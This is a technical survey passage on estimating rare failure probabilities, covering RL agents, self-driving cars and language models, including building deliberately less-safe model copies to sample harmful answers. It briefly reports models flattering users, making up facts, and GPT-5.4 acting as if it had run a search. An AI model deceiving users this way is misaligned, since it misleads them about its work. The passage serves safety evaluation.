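Staged sampling needs a score that rises before the failure, but a tester often sees only whether a run ended badly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tackled this case at the Google-owned AI lab DeepMind. They tested agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. One agent has to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. The tester picks a starting pose, runs the agent for one episode, and records 1 if the body falls and 0 if it doesn't.

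After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Learning which poses are dangerous requires many examples of falls, and collecting them from the finished agent would take far more episodes than training it did. But earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and records of those falls already existed. Uesato and colleagues used those records to train a failure predictor f(x), a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from a start x.

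### Screening the starts

Running the predictor costs almost nothing compared with running an episode, so the tester can use it to choose which starts to try. To estimate the failure probability, the tester takes these steps:

1. Draw a start x from the original distribution p.
2. Accept it with probability f(x)^α, where α is a number the tester chooses. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from the accepted start. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total.
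4. Repeat until the agent has run T times.
5. Divide the total by T and multiply by Z, the average of f(x)^α over a large separate sample from p.

The accepted starts follow the shifted distribution q(x) = p(x)f(x)^α/Z, so each has importance weight Z/f(x)^α. Only step 3 runs the agent. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as f(x) stays above some positive minimum.

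Searching for a single failure is simpler. The tester draws 10,000 poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest f(x), and repeats with new poses until the agent falls. Drawing new poses each time keeps the tester from repeatedly using one that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single most dangerous pose.

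### Why the best exponent is one half

Accepting starts in proportion to their chance of failure, which means setting α to 1, would be right if the start alone decided the outcome. But the agent and its surroundings also behave randomly in ways the tester can't control, so the same start can lead to a fall in one episode and not in the next.

Let f*(x) be the true chance of failure from x, and let C be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. One weighted outcome has variance E_q[w²C] − μ². Averaging over the uncontrolled randomness replaces C with f*(x), so

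E_q[w²C] = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]² · f*(x) = Σ p(x)² f*(x)/q(x).

The best q makes this sum as small as possible. Since the probabilities q(x) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ p(x)√f*(x))² ≤ Σ p(x)² f*(x)/q(x).

The left side doesn't depend on q, so no shifted distribution can do better than that value. The two sides are equal exactly when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f*(x), which corresponds to α = 1/2.

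When f*(x) is small, √f*(x) is close to the standard deviation of the outcome from x, so the rule favors starts whose outcomes are most uncertain. If the start determines the outcome, f*(x) is always 0 or 1, so it equals its square root and the rule gives the ideal distribution q* from before. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) dates the solution for fixed outcomes to the 1950s and describes the one for random outcomes as recent.

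For any other α, a perfect predictor gives

E_q[w²C] = (Σ p(x) f*(x)^α) · (Σ p(x) f*(x)^(1−α)).

Swapping α and 1 − α leaves this unchanged, so if every start has some chance of failure, α = 1 has the same variance as α = 0, which is naive sampling.

Suppose one start in 1,000 is hard, with a 1% chance of failure, and the rest are easy, with a one-in-a-million chance. The overall failure probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and hard starts account for 91% of it.

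| α | Hard starts in the sample | Hit rate | Episodes for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive sampling) | 0.1% | 0.0011% | 9.1 million |
| 0.25 | 1% | 0.010% | 1.7 million |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.091% | 1.0 million |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.50% | 1.7 million |
| 1 | 91% | 0.91% | 9.1 million |

The hit rate keeps rising with α, but when α is above 0.5 the error grows again because the tester runs too few easy starts. A tilt with too low a temperature had a similar problem.

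Uesato and colleagues kept α adjustable because real predictors are imperfect. They suggest a larger α for a predictor that overestimates the chance of failure and a smaller α for one that underestimates it.

### The assumption that agents fail alike

Records from weaker agents are useful only if those agents failed in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues describe an ideal case, in which the probability that agent θ fails from start x is g(x)h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the agent's general weakness. If an earlier agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g.

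The predictor's estimate of h may still be badly wrong for the final agent, because that agent rarely fails. But h is the same for every start, so it cancels when the program normalises q. To choose good starts, the program only needs the predictor to estimate accurately how dangerous they are relative to one another.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. The predictor's inputs therefore include how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions, so the predictor can learn that some weaknesses disappear sooner than others. Uesato and colleagues left out data from the start of training, when the agents failed all the time.

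Uesato and colleagues also tried a search that reran the starts from which the agent had failed in training, most recent first. For the typical humanoid agent, this search took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, far fewer than naive sampling, but for one agent it never found any. Remembering past failures isn't enough by itself, because an agent can learn to handle the starts it has practised and still fail from similar ones.

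The harder case is a finished agent with a weakness that its predecessors didn't have. This could well happen, since some humanoid agents from later in training failed more often than earlier ones. If the predictor gives the new weakness a low score, the estimate will usually be too low.

Two features of the method reduce this risk. A predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate danger, and the humanoid's predictor gives higher scores to poses unlike any in its records. Neither feature guarantees that the sample will include a new kind of failure.

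### Finding a fall and measuring how often falls happen

In the second experiment, an agent drives a simulated car and fails if it hits a wall. The starting condition is the shape of the track. The search figures in the table are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the reference probability 95% of the time.

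| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, naive sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction for search | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the probability, naive sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the probability, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction for estimation | 14 times | 34 times |

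Finding a fall took 77 hours on average with naive sampling and 6 minutes with the predictor, which took 70 minutes to train. Including training time, the search was 61 times faster for falls and 27 times faster for driving.

A predictor helps much less with estimation than with search, because an estimate has to cover every important kind of failure. Randomness that the tester doesn't control also limits how much a predictor helps. In the example with hard and easy starts, a searcher with a perfect predictor would run only hard starts and need 100 episodes on average instead of 91,000. For estimation, the same predictor reduces the number of episodes only by a factor of nine, because the tester still has to measure how often the agent fails from easy starts, and those failures are rare whichever easy start the tester chooses.

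Uesato and colleagues treat the accuracy of their estimates as evidence of good coverage, since the estimates would have varied widely if a kind of failure had been badly undersampled. They checked the estimates against reference probabilities from 5 million naive episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The accuracy is reasonable evidence that the predictor didn't miss most of the failures, but an estimate that left out half the failure probability would still be within a factor of three of the correct value.

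### Choosing among fifty agents

A developer can also use the estimates to decide which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and looked for the most reliable. With naive sampling, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing among them. Even 500,000 episodes, more than the agent's training had taken, weren't enough to identify the most reliable version. Divided equally, that is 10,000 episodes per version, and a version that fails once in 110,000 episodes has a 91% chance of completing them all without a fall.

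With the predictor, the weak versions soon failed, and the version the tester selected was more than three times as reliable as the naive choice. To check this, Uesato and colleagues ran another 160,000 naive episodes for each version, which took 231 days of processor time, and two versions still hadn't failed.

They also propose running naive sampling in parallel to guard against a bad predictor. If the naive sample contains at least several failures, the tester uses the naive estimate, and otherwise uses the predictor-based one. This takes at most about twice as many episodes as naive sampling alone. Like the combined estimate that Corso and colleagues mention, it helps little when failures are too rare to appear in the naive sample.

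### Crash rates for self-driving vehicles

People who test self-driving vehicles usually have a continuous score, such as the distance to the nearest car. Their main difficulty is specifying the original distribution, which has to describe how other people drive.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) placed a self-driving car among five other cars on a simulated 2 km stretch of Californian highway. Neural networks trained on videos of real traffic drove the other cars. The shifted distribution changed where those cars started, how fast they were going and how they drove. To find it, O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. They ran a batch of simulations, picked out the few in which the self-driving car came closest in time to a collision, adjusted the distribution to make similar simulations more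 common, and repeated the process with a new batch. Under the resulting distribution, the other cars boxed the self-driving car in, and the traffic behind it drove 20% faster.

Shifted sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. O'Kelly and colleagues checked their probability estimates against 1.3 million naive simulations, not against real crashes. For the rarest event, 100,000 shifted simulations gave a probability of (2.0 ± 0.9) × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ from the naive simulations. For a more common event, the shifted simulations gave 1.08 × 10⁻³ and the naive ones 1.33 × 10⁻³. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors, which could be due to chance or imperfect coverage.

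Longer drives in heavier traffic involve many more random choices, and the importance weight multiplies a ratio for every one of them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that the resulting variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenes. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, keep most of the ratios at exactly 1 by letting the surrounding traffic drive naturally except at critical moments, when they make one selected vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability of the dangerous action.

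The reward used to train that network penalises crashes that have large weights, because they make the estimate noisy. If the network generates its own training data, it can avoid the penalty by no longer producing those crashes, which makes the estimate too low. Feng and colleagues saw this happen and solved it by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance at critical moments.

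On a simulated two-lane highway, their method needed about 91,000 drives of 400 metres to reach a precision for which naive sampling needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. Its estimate agreed with 234 million naive drives in the same simulator on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of the crashes. But at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive, those naive drives contained only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate calculated from them has a relative error of about 16%. The same traffic, without retraining, also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, and did so about 1,000 times faster than naive sampling. This is some evidence that different drivers fail in related situations.

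Feng and colleagues then tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for naive sampling, and estimated the speed-up at around 100,000 times. These tests used simplified models of other drivers. They did not compare any of their estimates with the crash rate of self-driving cars on public roads.

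Researchers have compared simulated human traffic with real crash data. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives a simulated crash rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per kilometre at one roundabout, where the real rate was 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. This supports the original distribution, but it doesn't test an estimate for a self-driving car.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same research group, has the same limit. Its method scores each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle by multiplying the manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it causes a crash. It then makes the dangerous manoeuvres of the highest-scoring vehicle more likely. The method estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test, so it is efficient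 only if the car tends to crash where a human would.

The simulated drivers also make mistakes, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, and the program adjusts how often they do so until the mix of crashes resembles real records. *Part II* of the same work (2026) reports 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile for simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan. The two rates are very close partly because of this fitting.

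Liu, Wang and colleagues then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track. They estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate, and described the speed-up only as "orders of magnitude". They report no naive estimate for comparison, though one was feasible, since 33,000 simulated miles would contain about 100 crashes at that rate. Because Autoware crashed so often, the result is weak evidence of how the method performs on a system that rarely crashes. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes that start with a perception error.

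The laps did reveal a fault that a model of human driving would probably not predict. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the testers reported it.

Commercial systems fail much less often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a self-driving truck by adding errors to its perceived position of a car cutting in. 2,000 naive simulations produced no collisions, which only shows that the collision rate is probably below 0.15%. A search by reinforcement learning caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly always through the same pattern of errors. A second method, which learns a distribution of dangerous errors, caused collisions in only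 3.1% of runs, but they were more varied and came from far more probable errors.

An engineer looking for a bug to fix might prefer the first method, which cost about 2 cents of computing per collision, compared with 52 cents for the second. The second is the better starting point for estimating a crash rate because its coverage is wider, though Warner and colleagues did not estimate a failure probability with either method. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry engineers say they already use similar rare-event methods, including staged sampling, and that the number of variables in a traffic scene is a key limitation.

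## Sampling from an altered copy of the model

Uesato and colleagues used earlier, worse versions of an agent to learn where it fails. A tester with access to a language model's internals can instead make a worse version deliberately and sample from it. The prompt stays fixed, the altered copy writes the answers, and the failure detector marks the bad ones. The copy's answers follow the shifted distribution q and the original model's follow p, so the tester weights each failure y by p(y)/q(y).

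An altered copy is a convenient shifted distribution because, as a language model, it outputs the probability of every token it writes, so the tester can compute the importance weights exactly. Nobody could specify by hand how the probabilities should change after every possible beginning of an answer, but as Yang and colleagues point out, a single change to the model's parameters shifts all of them together.

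### Why long answers are harder

An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios p/q. The error comes from differences between the failures' weights, and these differences grow as answers get longer. Tiny weights do no harm if they are equal for every failure, because then there is no mismatch.

Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently among failures with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the ratios typically differ by about 10%. The variances add, so for an answer of L tokens the logarithm of the weight is roughly normal with variance 0.01L. A sample of n failures is then equivalent to about n · exp(−0.01L) equally weighted ones.

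| Tokens in the answer | Failures needed to match 100 equally weighted ones | Median weight as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 165 | 78% |
| 200 | 740 | 37% |
| 500 | 15,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 million | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 49 billion | 0.005% |

With long answers, most of the average comes from a few failures with enormous weights. A sample of a few hundred answers will usually miss them, so the estimate will usually be too low. Real tokens aren't independent, and a copy may differ from the original a great deal at a few tokens and hardly at all elsewhere. A tester can try to make a copy like this.

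### Steered copies

Angell and colleagues alter the copy by steering, which means shifting the model's activations in a fixed direction while it writes. They find the direction without training, by comparing average activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A single number sets the strength of the shift. A stronger shift produces harmful answers more often, but they look less like the harmful answers the original model would write.

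Two more settings bring the sampling closer to the original model. One is the token-by-token mixture of the two models described earlier. The other lets the steered copy write the first few tokens and has the original model finish the answer, so every ratio after the switch is exactly 1. In the example above, switching after 50 tokens of a 500-token answer would reduce the failures needed from 15,000 to 165.

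The switch helps only if the opening largely decides whether the answer will be harmful. This is plausible for refusals, since a model that starts by agreeing to a request will often go on to fulfil it. The switch would help much less with an agent that deletes a database after forty sensible steps.

To choose the three settings, Angell and colleagues use a form of the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues applied to traffic. They draw answers y₁, …, y_N from copies with randomly chosen settings, then look for the setting φ that minimises

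−(1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) F(yᵢ) log q_φ(yᵢ).

A setting scores well if it gives high probability to the original model's most likely failures. Up to constants, the sum estimates KL(q*‖q_φ), the divergence that governs how many samples importance sampling needs. Scoring another setting takes only one more pass over the existing answers. But F is zero for harmless answers, so the tester learns nothing until some of the random copies fail. Any kind of failure that none of the copies produces has no effect on which setting is chosen.

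Angell and colleagues' main test used the 313 harmful requests from their experiment with 10,000 answers per request. For each model, they tuned the settings on a tenth of the requests and used those settings for all the requests. They then compared 1,000 samples per request from the altered copy with 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that importance sampling matched the ordinary estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

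They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts when asked leading but harmless questions, using 20 questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The reference probabilities are too rough to show much about rarer failures. If ten of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also leaves out every request with no harmful answer in 10,000, which are the requests where a tester most needs the method. This makes some of the remaining references too high. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer and being included, and its reference is then at least ten times too high.

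Some of the estimates are far too low for this check to cover. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹². That may be right, but we would also expect such a low estimate if the harmful answers sampled from the copy were all ones the original would almost never write, and the sample missed the more natural ones.

### Training a copy without seeing a failure

Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment for testers who have neither the examples needed for steering nor the failures needed to tune the settings. They train a small set of extra weights in the copy, using a search signal S in place of observed failures. For their main test event, the appearance of a chosen token, S is the average log-probability of that token over all positions in the answer. They can use the copy's gradients to raise S even if the token has never appeared.

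In more realistic cases, the signal could measure something the failure requires. An agent can't wipe a database without issuing a delete command, so S could be higher for answers that contain one. Many of those answers would be harmless because the agent lacks permission, but the failure detector would score them 0.

In each round, the program draws 128 answers from the current copy and adjusts the copy to increase the average of

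S(y) − λR(y), where R(y) = Σ KL(q(· | earlier tokens) ‖ p(· | earlier tokens)).

The sum has one term for each position in the answer, and each term compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The average of R over the copy's answers is KL(q‖p), so the objective has the same form as the one the exponential tilt maximises, with λ in place of the temperature T.

That penalty has the weakness described earlier, because it measures the distance from p while accuracy depends on the mismatch with q*. Yang and colleagues use it because a batch of the copy's answers gives a usable estimate of it. Unlike the mismatch χ², it depends mostly on answers the copy writes often.

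They tested several alternatives, including two that computed the penalty on different answers. Measuring the divergence on the original model's answers didn't stop the copy from concentrating on a few failures, because those answers almost never included a failure. Applying the penalty only to failures didn't restrain the copy in the early rounds, when there were no failures.

No fixed λ worked well for long. When it was too small, the copy collapsed onto a few ways of failing and the estimates came out far too low. When it was too large, the copy seldom failed. The program therefore adjusts λ after each round:

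λ ← λ · exp(η(ρ − e)),

where e is the effective sample size divided by the number of samples, ρ is its target and η is a small step size. λ also has a fixed minimum. Until a tenth of the batch are failures, e covers the whole batch and ρ is 0.005. But in a batch of 128, e can't be lower than 1/128, or about 0.008, so at this stage the rule can only loosen the penalty. It can tighten the penalty only after failures become common, when e covers the failures alone and ρ rises to 0.1.

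If the true ratio among failures is 0.1, then χ² is 9. With a hit rate of 30%, the variance formula gives a relative error of about 18% for 1,000 samples. The observed ratio can be much better than the true one if the copy has missed a kind of failure, and the training does not correct for a signal S that ignores that kind of failure.

### How much the training saves

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They required 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference probability. For ten tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token answers from GPT-2, the trained copies typically needed about 1,100 samples to meet this standard, whereas naive sampling needed about 92 million.

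Most of the computing time goes to training the copy. Including training lowers the speedup for those ten tokens from over 80,000 times to about 950 times, or roughly 37 minutes of computing instead of 25 days. The method still did well at 50 tokens, but that is only a few sentences, and an agent's output would require multiplying far more ratios.

With ten-token answers, the altered copies of Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 samples, compared with 350 for GPT-2. Gemma-2's vocabulary is five times larger, which may be part of the reason.

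Yang and colleagues also trained simpler copies with the same objective, adding a single vector to either the activations or the logits. These lost their advantage sooner as the required accuracy rose, so the extra flexibility of changing the model's weights seems useful. A version that reinforced the best-scoring answers seen so far did badly. A token with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ appeared only once in 64,000 samples from the resulting copy.

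Events that require several tokens were harder too. The table shows some of the results for ten-token answers from GPT-2.

| Tokens required | Probability | Samples, naive | Samples, trained copy | Saving with training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| a, the, king (in order) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |
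| the, was, and (any order) | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |
| the, was, village (any order) | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56 times |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

A saving below 1 means that using the trained copy took longer than naive sampling. For the most common event in the table, it took about 146 times as long. For single tokens, training a GPT-2 copy takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary answers, while naive sampling needs about 3/μ answers to meet the factor-of-ten standard for an event of probability μ. Training therefore saves time only when the event's probability is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Under a stricter standard, it would also save time for somewhat more common events.

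When the tokens can come in any order, the copy has to cover six orderings in roughly their original proportions, and the savings are smaller. A poorly matched search signal also reduces accuracy. Yang and colleagues used a copy trained to produce the token "connect" to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error grew when an event required additional tokens or when other tokens could replace "connect".

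### Against rewriting finished answers

Yang and colleagues compared their method with that of Dorman and colleagues, whose program repeatedly rewrites the ends of finished answers and favours higher-scoring answers. Both methods used the same score, and the rewriting method had 38% more computing time. The test covered five tokens with probabilities from 6 × 10⁻⁴ down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

The trained copies produced the chosen token in 17% to 62% of their answers, and all five estimates were within 36% of the reference. The rewriting method did about as well on the two most common tokens. For the other three, all with probabilities below 2 × 10⁻⁶, it never produced the token, so its estimates were zero.

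These results come from one run per token, by the developers of the competing method. They used the same ten strengths of tilt for every token, and the second token still appeared only about six times as often as in ordinary answers. A stronger tilt might have produced the rarer tokens. Still, the rewriting method can't make use of a token until it finds an answer containing it, while gradients can raise the token's probability before it has appeared.

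### Scoring unfinished answers

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a score for unfinished answers. The score ψ_t, called a twist, should be proportional to the chance that the first t tokens lead to a failure. The program extends many answers at once, and after each new token gives every answer the weight

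w_t = [p(token | earlier tokens) / q(token | earlier tokens)] · ψ_t/ψ_{t−1}.

It then draws a new set of partial answers in proportion to these weights, copying promising ones and dropping others. At the last token, the failure detector's output F replaces ψ_t. The estimate of μ is the product of the average weights at all token positions.

Multiplying together all the weights of one answer cancels the twists and leaves p(y)F(y)/q(y), the usual term in importance sampling. A bad twist therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Similarly, badly chosen groups in Weighted Ensemble don't bias its estimate.

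Training raises ψ on the beginnings of failing answers and lowers it on beginnings that the current twists already favour. Raising ψ requires examples of failing answers. If there are none, the program can use its own weighted samples, but these don't improve ψ until some of them fail.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-33M, asking for stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of stories to find one. Sampling stories normally and copying the promising beginnings eventually gave accurate estimates. Using the twists to change the token probabilities directly, which in effect creates an altered copy of the model, took orders of magnitude fewer samples. Copying promising beginnings as well then made no visible difference.

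Later results were less favourable. Liu and colleagues, as described earlier, found twisted sampling noisier than naive sampling on one prompt for the same model. Yang and colleagues tested a version on ten rare tokens and found it 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling, because copies of a few high-scoring beginnings replaced the rest. They used their own search signal instead of trained twists, so their result is weak evidence about the method as Zhao and colleagues designed it.

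### A check that needs one genuine failure

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to check an estimate by bounding log μ from below and above. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is, on average, at most log μ. If the tester replaces one of the samples with a genuine failure from the original model, the average becomes at least log μ. A large gap between the two averages is a sign of poor coverage.

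In the example of the model with two kinds of failure, the tester's copy produces A half the time and almost never produces B, so 1,000 samples give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷. Nine out of ten failures drawn from the original model are Bs, and a B has a weight of 0.09. Adding one B to the sample raises the estimate to about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is 900 times higher, so the tester knows that something is wrong. If the copy produced both kinds in their true proportions, the two estimates would nearly agree.

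The bound requires a failing answer drawn at random from the original model's failures, which is hard to get. In this example, it would take about a million ordinary answers to find one, and a one-in-a-billion failure would take about a billion. A failing answer found by a red team doesn't strictly qualify because it isn't drawn at random, but its weight is still worth computing as a warning.

### Reducing the noise afterwards

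A tester can also improve an estimate after sampling. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, first guess how likely each unfinished answer is to end in failure. The guess changes as the answer grows, and the final verdict equals the first guess plus all the changes. They replace each change with its average over every possible next token, computed from probabilities the model has already produced. This keeps the expected value the same, and with perfect guesses every answer would give exactly μ.

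Learned guesses are far from perfect. The technique lowered the variance of Dorman and colleagues' estimator by a median of 12%. Re and colleagues equate that reduction with about 900,000 additional answers, so the technique is worth using in a large run, but it can't help if the sample contains no failures.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

An altered copy can also be used without importance weights. In the 2026 forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri sample from a series of blends of a model and a less safe version of it. Each blend uses a weighted average of the two models' logits, with weight α on the original. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request and plot the logarithm of that rate against α. They then fit a straight line to the blends that comply less than half the time and extend it to α = 1 to estimate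 how often the original model complies.

The length of the answer doesn't matter here because there are no weights to multiply, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be right on average. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in their data and warn that it may not hold in other settings.

Extending a line also magnifies sampling errors. Suppose a blend with α = 0.4 complies 50% of the time and one with α = 0.6 complies 1% of the time. The line through these two points reaches 4 × 10⁻⁶ at α = 1. In a sample of 100 answers, one more harmful answer would raise the second rate to 2%, and the line would then reach 3 × 10⁻⁵, eight times higher. Pernice and Aranguri use blends 0.05 apart, so their lines usually have more points, which helps reduce this error.

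Their figure of 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled answers) comes from a task of sorting requests, not estimating probabilities. They took requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. They tested how well each method could separate the requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those it wouldn't. Extrapolation sorted them as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. A method could do well on this task even if all its probabilities were ten times too high.

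Importance sampling did worse on this task, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe version of the model. Angell and colleagues add mixing, switching and tuned settings to avoid the uneven weights that sampling directly from such a copy produces. The result is a reason not to use an off-the-shelf unsafe model as the shifted distribution, but we can't tell from it which of the two methods is better.

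### What each method needs, and how well it was checked

| Method | Needed beforehand | Check on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Steered copies (Angell and colleagues) | Contrasting examples, and failures for tuning | 10,000 ordinary answers per request |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | A search signal with gradients; no failures | References with errors near 1% for the rarest single tokens, and 7% to 9% for the rarest groups of tokens |
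| Twisted sampling (Zhao and colleagues) | Failing answers, or samples that sometimes fail | Upper and lower bounds, given a genuine failure |
| Rewriting answers (Dorman and colleagues) | A score that rises before the failure | Ordinary sampling, plus the five-token comparison |
| Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe version of the model | Whether 100,000 answers included a harmful one |

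Every method except rewriting requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the steered and trained copies also require access to its internals. Mostly only developers and people who test open-weight models can therefore use these methods.

Estimates have been verified best for the least realistic failures. Iterative Unalignment gave good estimates for events as rare as 10⁻⁹, but it used the probability of the token that defined the event as its search signal. Nobody has such a direct signal for an agent that abuses its permissions. Angell and colleagues studied answers that a developer would worry about, but could check their estimates only for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. None of these tests compares an estimate with an accurate reference value for a harmful answer whose probability is near 10⁻⁷. Getting that reference value by counting failures, with a 10% error, would take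 a billion answers.

Even with importance sampling, the judge would also have to be extremely reliable. If half of a copy's answers are failures with weights of 2 × 10⁻⁷, ordinary refusals can have weights of about 2. One refusal wrongly marked as harmful in a sample of 1,000 would add 0.002 to an estimate that should be 10⁻⁷. If one answer marked as harmful has a far larger weight than the others, a tester should read it before deciding whether it is a missed kind of failure or a mistake by the judge.

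## What the estimated probability refers to

Even when a sample covers every important kind of failure and the weights are exact, the result is only the probability that the failure detector returns 1 on inputs from the original distribution. A developer usually wants to know how often the model will do harm in public use. The two numbers can differ if real inputs don't follow the original distribution or the detector makes mistakes.

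Angell and colleagues note that the weighted estimate is right on average for any valid q, so the shifted distribution doesn't cause this gap. A poor q can make a single estimate badly wrong, but everyone who uses the same original distribution p and the same detector is estimating the same number. If two of them get clearly different answers, at least one has a bad sample. Changing p changes the number being estimated, so testers who choose different original distributions can get different answers and both be right.

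For example, the coding agent that deletes files when a request mixes two languages in a certain way has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ in ordinary use. At a bilingual company where one request in 1,000 mixes them that way, the agent's failure probability is 10⁻³.

### Real traffic has no formula

To compute a weight, the tester needs p(x), the probability of the sampled input. Wu and Hilton require an input distribution that someone can formally specify, but nobody can specify the probability of each message that users will type next month. If a red team succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the tester can't convert that 30% into a deployment rate, because p is unknown in every ratio p/q.

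A developer could train a classifier to tell the red team's prompts from real ones and use its output to estimate the ratio. But if users send such prompts once in a billion messages, an ordinary sample of real messages won't contain any, and the classifier's ratio will be a guess.

A log of past conversations helps more, because each of its N conversations has a known probability, 1/N, of being drawn at random. A tester can replay the risky-looking ones more often and weight the results to correct exactly for the extra replays. This is one way to do the skewed sampling that Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. However, the result only estimates how likely a failure is on conversations drawn from the log, so prompts that aren't in the log don't count towards it.

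Williams and colleagues' results show how much the choice of inputs matters, at least for fairly common failures. They tried to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common when OpenAI released a new model. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from replaying ordinary conversations had the right direction 92% of the time. Predictions from prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused earlier models to misbehave were right only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed that much, including some that the selected prompts don't cover, predictions from replaying conversations were right 84% of the time.

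Predictions based on older conversations were less accurate. Predicted rates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Rates also changed while a single model was in service, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions then.

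The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. Most of the gap came from differences between the test software and the live service, so the original distribution has to describe the model's tools and settings as well as what users type.

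### How far an estimate transfers

A tester who can't write down the deployment distribution may still be able to limit how different it is from p. Call the deployment distribution d, and suppose it gives each failing input at most K times the probability that p does:

d(x) ≤ K · p(x) whenever F(x) = 1.

Then the failure probability in deployment is

μ_d = Σ d(x)F(x) ≤ K · Σ p(x)F(x) = K · μ_p.

Harmless inputs drop out of both sums, so it doesn't matter how much more common they become.

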